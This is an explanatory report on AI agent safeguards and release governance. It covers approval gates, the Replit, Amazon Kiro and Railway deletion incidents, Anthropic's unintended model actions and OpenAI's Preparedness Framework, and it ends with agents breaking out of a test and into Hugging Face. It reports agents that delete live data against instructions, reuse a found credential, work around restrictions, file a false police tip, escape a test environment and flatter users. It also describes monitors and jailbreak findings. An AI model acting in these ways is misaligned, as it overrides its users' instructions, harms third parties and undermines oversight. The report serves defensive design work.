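In 2021, Willis thought the team could probably cut the deadline to 84 days the following year. It was still 90 days in November 2026, when the team announced a firmer timetable. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, sets the deadline at 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028. The grace period and the extra 30 days for installing fixes ended immediately. The team now publishes each flaw on the deadline, regardless of whether or when the vendor fixed it. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, notes that hardware flaws may still get extra time.

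Silvanovich attributes the change to large language models, which help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out from a patch what it fixes. She considers it reasonable to assume that an attack can follow a patch immediately, in which case withholding details for 30 days afterwards protects nobody. Kovacs (2026) reported for SecurityWeek that Google has also found that flaws discovered with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine.

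Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Of the 107 reports on its 2026 list, it made 56 in the ten weeks before 3 November. The team can no longer negotiate with vendors over each flaw, which is partly why it stopped making publication depend on a fix. It will still track fixes and tell vendors when one is missing.

The team used to argue that turning one of its reports into an attack took considerable skill and effort, but AI reduces both. The case for deadlines now depends more on the argument that attackers will find the flaw anyway, which has become stronger. Silvanovich accepts that waiting still has some short-term benefit, so the team is shortening the deadline in stages.

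Project Zero is keeping the early notices, though they may also reveal more than the team expected in 2025. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A product's name is a much weaker clue than a published fix, but it does tell an attacker where to start looking.

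Vendors raised two further worries when Project Zero consulted them. They might fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones from people who set no deadline, much as the urgent-first rule in the queue model makes everything else wait. A vendor that cannot meet a deadline may also stop trying. The team hopes that a gradual timetable will push vendors to handle every report better. It had already acknowledged that some vendors put its reports first, and it wants other researchers to set deadlines too, so that vendors have to invest in faster repairs overall.

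The team already tried waiting a fixed 90 days in 2020, and Willis reported the next year that it had not noticeably changed how quickly vendors produced repairs. Any improvement will therefore probably have to come from the shorter deadlines of 60 days in 2027 and 30 days in 2028. Of the 46 flaws in the 2026 group, vendors closed 21 within 60 days and 15 within 30. At that pace, the 2027 deadline would have led Project Zero to publish 25 of the flaws before the vendor had finished, and the 2028 deadline 31. Some of those vendors were probably working to the 90-day date and could have finished sooner. Oracle, for instance, closed five newer reports in 36 days each, which would meet the 2027 deadline but miss the 2028 deadline by six days.

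## Approval gates for AI agents that act on live systems

Google's freezes and disclosure deadlines begin only after a service fails or someone finds a flaw. That can be too late when an AI agent can delete a company's data with one command. An approval gate holds the command for approval before it takes effect, which is why the hypothetical team wanted one for its email agent. Since July 2025, Replit, Amazon and Railway have each tightened their controls after an AI agent reportedly deleted part of a live system. Of the three, only Replit is known to have been working on the missing safeguard beforehand.

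### How a gate works

When the email agent tries to send a message, the request goes to the gate, a program that applies fixed rules to decide whether to carry it out, hold it for a person or refuse it.

The rules depend mainly on reversibility (how easily someone could undo the action) and reach (how many people, or how much money or data, it could affect). The email team might sort its agent's actions like this:

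| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Yes | Nobody outside the company | Allows it |
| Confirm a delivery date that matches the shipping record | No, but a correction is easy | One customer | Sends it and keeps a copy for spot checks |
| Offer a refund | Only by breaking a promise | One customer, up to $500 | Holds it for one employee |
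| Write to every customer | No | 8,000 customers | Holds it for two employees |

The reviewer needs to see the action itself, including the full text, every recipient and any attachment, because a summary written by the agent could leave out the mistake the reviewer needs to catch. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes a version of this at Railway, which hosts other companies' software. Railway's dashboard collects a customer's changes into a list of differences that the customer can review, and none of the changes takes effect until the customer presses a button.

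The gate must then send exactly what the reviewer approved. It can store a hash of the approved email, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. If the agent rewrites the email after approval, the hashes no longer match and the gate holds the email again. The gate also records who approved what, and when.

If the reviewer has gone home or the checking program has crashed, the email stays in the queue. Engineers call this refusing by default. It annoys customers waiting for an answer, so there is always some temptation to let emails through during a fault.

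An approval gate doesn't help if the agent has another way to send email. The simplest precaution is to give the mail account's password to the gate and not to the agent. Telling the agent to ask first is not a gate, because the agent can still send email if it ignores or misreads the instruction.

### Why products launch without one

In a sales demonstration, an agent without an approval gate answers a complaint within seconds, while one with a gate leaves the audience waiting for someone to approve the draft. The rest of the product works equally well either way, so the gate looks like a mere delay until the agent makes a serious mistake. Review also takes two and a half hours of staff time a day if the agent writes 300 drafts and an employee spends 30 seconds on each.

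Adding the gate later can be harder than including it at the start. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, to carry out every authorised command immediately. If Railway began requiring a person to approve each deletion, a script running overnight would stall until someone woke up and approved it. Selvanayagam and colleagues suspected that this same problem explained their finding that developers rarely remove the first shortcut in a file.

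### Replit's shared database

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app this way. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, with eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later acknowledged breaking an instruction not to proceed without human approval. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

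The agent could reach the live data because Replit gave each app a single database for both development and real use. Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him this was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, considered "production" a grand word for a quickly built test project and pointed out that Replit's instructions described how to restore an earlier version. Both points are fair, but in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, still called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He said Replit would now separate development databases from live ones automatically.

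Replit released the separation as a beta on 21 July, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs. That was three days after Lemkin made the deletion public, and Replit could move this fast because it was already testing the change. Replit's Vic Kim was "currently testing dev/prod DB split", according to a reply in *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a thread on Replit's user forum. The reply links to a social media post whose ID number dates it to 2 July. In another thread, *Multiple Databases?*, a customer reports that Replit's support staff had recommended a second project to hold live data.

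Replit had probably promised the separation even earlier. An undated company post, which Plushcap also summarises, lists it among several new security features. The post also lists Replit Auth, a sign-in system that appears in release notes Replit (2025) published in mid-May. If both features belong to the same launch, Replit announced the safeguard two months before the deletion.

This was therefore a deferred safeguard, though Replit was actively building it. A beta also made sense, since a faulty migration could itself have destroyed customers' data. The weakness was that the agent kept its access to live data in the meantime. As an interim control, Replit could have made the agent's software stop and ask the user before deleting any table.

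Replit gave new apps separate databases first. Its *Fix a published app using a shared database* later set a shutdown date of 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the beta began, for older databases that some published apps still shared with other apps. Customers who had not moved their apps by then risked downtime or permanent data loss. The deadline made customers responsible for the last step, though some may not have known they were affected, but it ensured that the old arrangement would end.

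According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database, so its mistakes there do not directly change live data. This is a boundary rather than an approval gate, because it puts the dangerous action out of reach, so nobody has to review it. A boundary is usually the better safeguard where one is possible, but the email agent can't rely on one alone because its purpose is to write to real customers.

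According to PulseAugur, Replit also introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without it making any. When Replit first promised such a mode, SaaStr objected that it would not truly enforce a code freeze. A customer who switches back to the ordinary mode is again relying on the agent to follow instructions.

### Amazon's missing second reviewer

According to TechTarget, the Financial Times reported on 19 February 2026 that Amazon employees using the company's AI tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The better-documented outage happened in December 2025 and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Unnamed employees said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reported that this took one system down for 13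 hours in parts of mainland China.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the December outage had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the outage. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". That report relies on unnamed sources, so only the December outage is well enough established to draw lessons from.

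Both sides of the exchange say that the engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have had. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default before any action. The Verge reported that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on a change, but that in this case it had its operator's permissions. Amazon's statement leaves open whether Kiro asked the engineer before deleting the environment. Even if it did, Amazon's usual requirement for a second person's approval evidently did not apply.

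An agent that tries whatever might complete its task is more likely than an engineer to use excess permissions. An engineer with too much access may go years without using it, and would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix something smaller. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage, and the permissions would have allowed that.

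Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The AI tools had no such requirement before the incidents, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the Financial Times report. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Reviewing access is also different from reviewing actions. If a colleague approves an engineer's access at 9 am, an agent working under that engineer's account might delete an environment at 11 am without anyone checking the command first. Requiring approval for each destructive command would prevent this but slow engineers down.

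Amazon also had a reason to avoid slowing the use of its AI tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that the company's leaders had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. No one has shown that the goal contributed to the outage. Still, managers have little reason to add a check if they must report how many engineers use a tool but not how often someone checks its work.

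### One command to Railway

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its data on Railway. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database while working in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a news report collected by AI Incident Database, the agent had a problem with its login details, searched the code, and found a token, a password meant for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the token to delete a storage volume with a single command.

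According to Abdelwahab's account for Railway, a customer who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same command through the API, the data disappeared at once and the backups looked unavailable. Abdelwahab calls this route a "legacy endpoint" and admits that the agent bypassed many protections Railway had already built. As at Amazon, the safeguard existed elsewhere. Abdelwahab does not mention any earlier plan to extend it, so Railway seems to have overlooked the gap rather than postponed closing it.

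The token made matters worse because it gave access to the customer's entire account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose.

Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to a post by PocketOS's founder that Tom's Hardware quotes. It also extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. The change took only days, presumably because the delay already worked in the dashboard. Railway's engineers could have found the gap with very little effort if a release gate had required them to list every way to delete data and show that each had the delay.

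If nobody responds, a delayed action goes ahead, while an approval gate blocks it. Railway, for example, deletes the data after 48 hours unless the customer objects. The delay suits deletions because the owner of a missing database usually notices within minutes. It would work less well for the email agent, because even if the team held every email for an hour, nobody would be looking for the bad one.

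Railway has also deferred work on how customers choose a token. Abdelwahab writes that the company will "take another look" at this, but gives no date and names nobody responsible. In the same post, Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which offers them a fixed set of commands, and says that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong because the restriction holds only while the server is the agent's sole route to Railway, and the PocketOS agent got in with a token it had found on disk.

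### Forms that anyone can fill in

Withholding passwords from an agent does not stop it from using public websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, while Anthropic was testing it or using it internally. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

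The Business Times reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This blunt measure makes tests less like real use, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which public forms a model might fill in. A gate for the email agent would likewise have to control the agent's internet connection as well as its mail account.

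Relying on the model to recognise when a system is real would also be unwise. Anthropic examined earlier incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one test, researchers edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely, but attacked anyway. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to attack.

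### When people approve almost everything

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Critics of approval gates argue that people who approve prompts all day stop reading them. They say the gate then delays work without making it safer, and lets the company blame the employee who approved the action.

The approval rate alone does not prove this, because if 99 of every 100 drafts are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent. The important figure is the share of harmful drafts that reviewers approve. The email team could measure it by adding a few deliberately faulty drafts to the queue each week, with sending disabled for them, and counting how many get approved.

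If reviewers turn out to be careless, the team can ask them to review less. Suppose that three of the agent's 300 daily drafts are harmful. A tired employee who reads all 300 catches half of the harmful ones, so an average of 1.5 a day reach customers. If an automatic filter instead sends the employee only the 15 riskiest drafts, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and the rest go out unreviewed, the employee can spend two minutes on each and catches 90 per cent of the harmful drafts among them. About 0.6 a day then reach customers, and the review takes half an hour instead of two and a half hours.

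In this example, the filter has to pass on more than about 56 per cent of the harmful drafts for review to do better than having the tired employee read everything. If it passes on only half, about 1.65 harmful drafts a day get through. The team therefore has to test the filter on real drafts before relying on it, which it can't do until the agent has written some.

Software can block some dangerous actions on its own, so staff do not have to approve hundreds of harmless steps to stop a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, which monitors models during tests. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can still miss dangerous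 actions, and it is easier to build for a narrow danger such as escape than for a vague one such as sending an email the company would regret.

Adding more checks helps less than one might expect. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety design for AI systems, derives a limit on what several checks can achieve together. Write e1 and e2 for the share of harmful actions that each of two checks misses under normal conditions, and g for the probability that some common cause disables both. The chance that both miss a harmful action is then at most

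g + (1 − g) × e1 × e2.

If the filter and the employee each miss 10 per cent and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1 per cent. But if a fault in the review system hides part of the email from both of them 5 per cent of the time, the share they both miss rises to about 6 per cent. Adding a third check with the same miss rate, affected by the same fault, lowers that share only to 5.1 per cent, so the team would do better to repair the review system.

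### Switched off until the gate works

The email team could have launched on time without its approval gate by leaving out the agent's ability to send email. The agent would have read customers' messages and written drafts, and employees would have sent them from their own mail program. The release rule is that external actions stay switched off until the gate has passed its tests.

"Switched off" has to mean that the agent has no mail password and no open internet connection. Telling the agent not to send mail would be no stronger than Lemkin's code freeze, which was also only an instruction. The product manager should not be able to switch sending on alone, because they would face the same temptation when the next promised date approached.

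This rule changes the team's incentives. In the procrastination model, the team put off the gate because the harm from each sprint without it was 2, below the threshold of 4.3. If the agent cannot send email, most of that harm disappears, but the sales department lacks a feature it has promised to customers. If that absence counts as a harm of 5 per sprint, the team builds the gate at once. The sales department's promises, which pushed the gate out of the release before the launch, now give the team a reason to finish it.

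One good argument for waiting was that the team did not yet know which emails were dangerous. The rule addresses this too, because the team can record which drafts employees correct before sending them. After a month, the team would have evidence for sorting the agent's actions and testing a filter, without having let the agent email any customers directly.

A team that is eager to switch on sending may build a poor gate. It should therefore agree on the tests before the launch:

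- Two employees open the same draft, which is the case that broke the original screen.
- Someone changes an email after a reviewer has approved it.
- The checking program stops while emails are waiting.
- The agent tries to send an email by some route other than the gate.

The controls at Amazon and Railway would have failed the last of these. Once the gate passes, the team can turn on one type of email at a time, starting with delivery confirmations.

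Some products lose nearly all their value if a person must approve each action. An agent that shuts down a failing server at night is of little use if it has to wait for an engineer to wake up. For such an agent, it would be more sensible to allow a narrow list of reversible actions without individual approval and keep all other actions disabled.

### A signed record of what is missing

Someone still has to record which safeguards the team left out and make sure the record matters. Eslamimehr's design does this with a signed release manifest, a file that accompanies each version of an AI system. The manifest identifies the exact model, instructions and tools, and lists accepted risks, unresolved findings, the roles of the people who approved the release, and an expiry date. Independent security and safety approvers sign it digitally, so any later change to the file invalidates their signatures.

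Before the system can run, software checks that

- the signatures are valid and the expiry date has not passed;
- no finding classed as blocking remains open;
- access controls, monitoring, rollback (a way to return to an earlier version), security and approval are all in place;
- the measured risk in each area, such as fraud or cyberattacks, is within its limit.

The system stays offline if it fails any of these checks, however well it does on the others. A material change to the system cancels the permission, and the developer must test the system and obtain signatures again.

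The manifest does not name an owner for each accepted risk. US agencies have to do so in their lists of weaknesses, and the email team could borrow the idea. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | Email agent, first release, 1 March |
|---|---|
| Switched on | Reading customers' emails and saving drafts |
| Switched off | Sending emails and issuing refunds |
| Deferred safeguard | Approval gate |
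| Accepted risk | An employee may send a faulty draft without reading it properly |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Interim control | A supervisor checks 20 sent emails a day |
| Expiry date | 30 April |
| Consequence | Drafting stops too, unless both signatories approve a new record |
| Signed by | Head of engineering and head of security |

The consequence is mild enough to enforce, unlike shutting down the systems at the Office of Personnel Management. If the email agent stops drafting on 30 April, employees would be irritated at having to write their own replies again, as they did in February, but nobody would be tempted to call it an emergency.

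The design has had very little testing. Eslamimehr built a formal model of a release with eight states and eleven transitions. Model-checking software confirmed that, in the model, a system can go live only if it meets every prerequisite, and that it becomes inactive after its record expires or changes. A small set of automated tests covered other parts of the logic. The signing, access and rollback services exist only as specifications, and nobody has used the record to govern a real release. The paper also reports 840 calls to ten commercial models, but these tested how the models answered harmful and harmless questions without using tools, so they provide no evidence about the release record.

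The formal model also cannot show how people would fill in the record. Only findings classed as blocking stop a release, so a team in a hurry could list the missing gate as an accepted risk, collect two signatures and launch with sending switched on. Microsoft's response centre did something similar when it decided that Harris's discovery did not cross a security boundary. The email team's company would therefore need to rule in advance, for every product, that a missing approval gate always blocks external actions.

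## OpenAI's launch rules and monitoring gaps

The email team's company needed a rule, set in advance, about which missing safeguard always blocks a release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published such rules since December 2023, basing the safeguards a model must have on how much harm it could help cause. Two problems in 2026 exposed gaps in these rules. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of launching a model without some of the required safeguards, and OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI had not extended its best monitoring to those tests.

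### Two levels of danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the rules, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

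A model reaches the "High" level if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, such as by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it would create an unprecedented danger, such as by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

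In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It deferred that work and said that if a model reached the Critical level first, it would "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards. Stopping work on its best model would hurt OpenAI far more than an overdue ticket hurts a software team. But OpenAI set no due date for the work, and it decides whether a model has reached the Critical level.

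### Who can stop a launch

Before a release, OpenAI's staff test the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. For a model that crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each one, how well they work and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

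The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Microsoft, if a security advisor refuses to sign off on a product, it can't be released until executives settle the dispute. A refusal by OpenAI's group doesn't block a release, so a chief executive in a hurry can disagree and go ahead. The board could intervene, but it would have to overturn a decision already made.

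The framework sets no expiry date on the chief executive's acceptance of a risk. It also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, welcomed the framework's attention to risks from models used inside the company. But it said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

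### GPT-4o's one-week review and the flattering update

OpenAI had already struggled to keep launch dates from overriding safety reviews. In 2024, people familiar with the launch of GPT-4o told the Washington Post that the company had treated the model's safety as a foregone conclusion. One said OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe", according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*, a title that quotes the same person.

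OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. According to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, another, unnamed company representative acknowledged that OpenAI had squeezed the review into a single week and said it was rethinking its approach. Both statements can be true if staff finished every test that week. But a week leaves little time to act on a bad result, and a team that has already planned a party has an incentive not to find problems.

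On 25 April 2025, ten days after the date on its new framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It launched anyway because its measurements and trials with users looked good, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and its research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of its launch process.

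The framework could not have stopped the update, because flattery falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI therefore added a launch rule under which problems with a model's behaviour would be grounds to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. The rule gives a tester's vague worry more weight, but only when OpenAI is preparing a launch.

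### The wording dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and might deceive them or sabotage their work.

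The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction (Nolan, 2026). It had explained this in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

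The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" when it describes the risk, but the requirement beside that description has no such condition. A separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities in any of the three areas. That sentence is part of the entry on long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it too applies only to autonomous models. Even so, the Midas Project's reading of the requirement is more natural. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

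The choice of reading may matter less than it seems, because on either one OpenAI needed good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Under the framework's appendix, OpenAI can meet the misalignment requirement by using evaluations of long-range autonomy to show that a model is unable to act autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. Its other evidence was the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that this evidence could not settle the matter, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks on its own.

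The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. Microsoft's teams, by contrast, agree on their limit for known flaws at the start of a project and should never relax it afterwards. OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule all along, but because it published its interpretation with the model, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had clarified the rule or changed it.

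### Repairs promised without a date

The system card also contains two deferrals that attracted less attention. OpenAI had begun monitoring its staff's use of coding models five months earlier, but it reviewed the models' actions only after they happened. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring therefore could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal risks would require. The company was speeding up work on monitoring, evaluations and other safeguards because it considered it important to improve them "ahead of more capable systems", but it set no date for doing so.

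The other deferral concerned a filter meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get forbidden requests past a filter. They found six that worked on all of their sample requests and 14 that worked on most. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the testers' jailbreaks were "not blocking and will be remediated", but again gave no date for the fixes.

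OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching anyway. The filter was one of several layers, and a user who got past it could still lose access when OpenAI reviewed suspicious accounts. OpenAI later wrote that it had improved its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February. Frequent releases can therefore serve as deadlines for fixing safeguards, provided that someone checks each time which earlier problems remain. OpenAI's public account does not show whether anyone tracked the February jailbreaks until each was fixed.

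### California's fines and Illinois's audits

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they comply. Nolan reports that the law defines these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and that penalties could reach millions of dollars.

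The law does not specify which safeguards developers must adopt. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the minimum as adopting a plan of one's choice and communicating honestly about it, "changing it as needed". A developer can therefore lower its risk of a violation by promising less, and vague wording gives it a defence if accused. Still, the law gives the Midas Project somewhere to take its complaint, which Andrew Harris did not have at Microsoft.

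OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nolan reported no enforcement action in the days after the launch. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so its silence is not evidence that the state cleared OpenAI.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the requirements of California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. If California treats the new document as the one OpenAI must follow, promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce.

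An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who read OpenAI's framework in 2025 might have asked what "large-scale internal deployment" meant and how OpenAI planned to measure autonomy. However, yearly audits are slow compared with the industry's pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and a model it rated Critical in September, so both launches could have fallen between two audits.

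### Warnings in May and June

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of it. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI gave dates for what its staff had noticed and how they had responded:

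| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had compromised an internal service | Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and tests resumed on 7 July |
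| 19 July | Another security alert led to the same kind of test | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, after the first three entries. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about it for a week. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer.

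The on-call staff's advice in June is easier to criticise in hindsight. An alert about hacking during a test of hacking can look like the test working as planned, and stopping would have wasted an expensive run. The larger failure was that nobody combined the warnings. The leaders who handled the July incident did not realise what the agents' earlier activity meant, although another team had seen some of it in May. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". After the flattering update, it had adopted a rule to act on worrying signs even without firm measurements, but that rule applied to launches, and no launch was under way.

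The Preparedness Framework had a similar limit. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI is about to deploy, though OpenAI can choose to apply it earlier if it expects severe risks during development. Microsoft's release review missed a product that customers already had, while OpenAI's rules were weakest before a release, when a model's abilities were least known.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently. They analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' work, and METR praised OpenAI for the access it gave. But Forlini reports that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the decisions in May and June that had let the tests continue. OpenAI said it was still reviewing those decisions itself.

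By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Tests without the usual protection

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests because it wanted to know how dangerous the models could be, and testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. That is a good reason to switch off the filters that block cyberattacks. But the tests also ran without other protections that customers get, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later found that using the customer version of its software and instructions in the same test could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer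 systems.

Reasoning monitors were also missing. These programs read the notes a model writes to itself as it works and alert people to signs of deception or unauthorised access. They could have run without spoiling the measurement, since a monitor that only watches does not change what the model can do. OpenAI already used them on most of its staff's coding agents and on many of its main training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

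OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the claim is about the monitors as of August, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The version available in early July might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and when someone received an alert on 27 June, they let the test continue.

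None of these OpenAI documents shows that the company had formally postponed the missing monitoring. They contain no exception, due date or decision to add monitors to these tests later. OpenAI describes choosing which work to monitor first. Expense may have been a factor, because monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, but OpenAI does not give that as the reason.

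OpenAI came closest to a deferral in February, when it promised to improve internal safeguards ahead of more capable systems. The promise was too general to commit it to monitoring any particular test. Five months later, OpenAI was running a more capable system without the monitors and had not missed any deadline. If it had listed each kind of work that its monitors did not yet cover, with an owner and a date, the list would have included the hacking tests, and someone would have had to justify running them without monitoring.

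### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the breach, uses tools during tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the people on call then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

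A run with a severe alert should now stop unless somebody shows that it is safe to continue, whereas the 27 June test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. A tired engineer at 3 am no longer has to justify stopping an expensive run on a suspicion. This still requires the monitor to rate the alert as severe and the engineer to follow the rule, so OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

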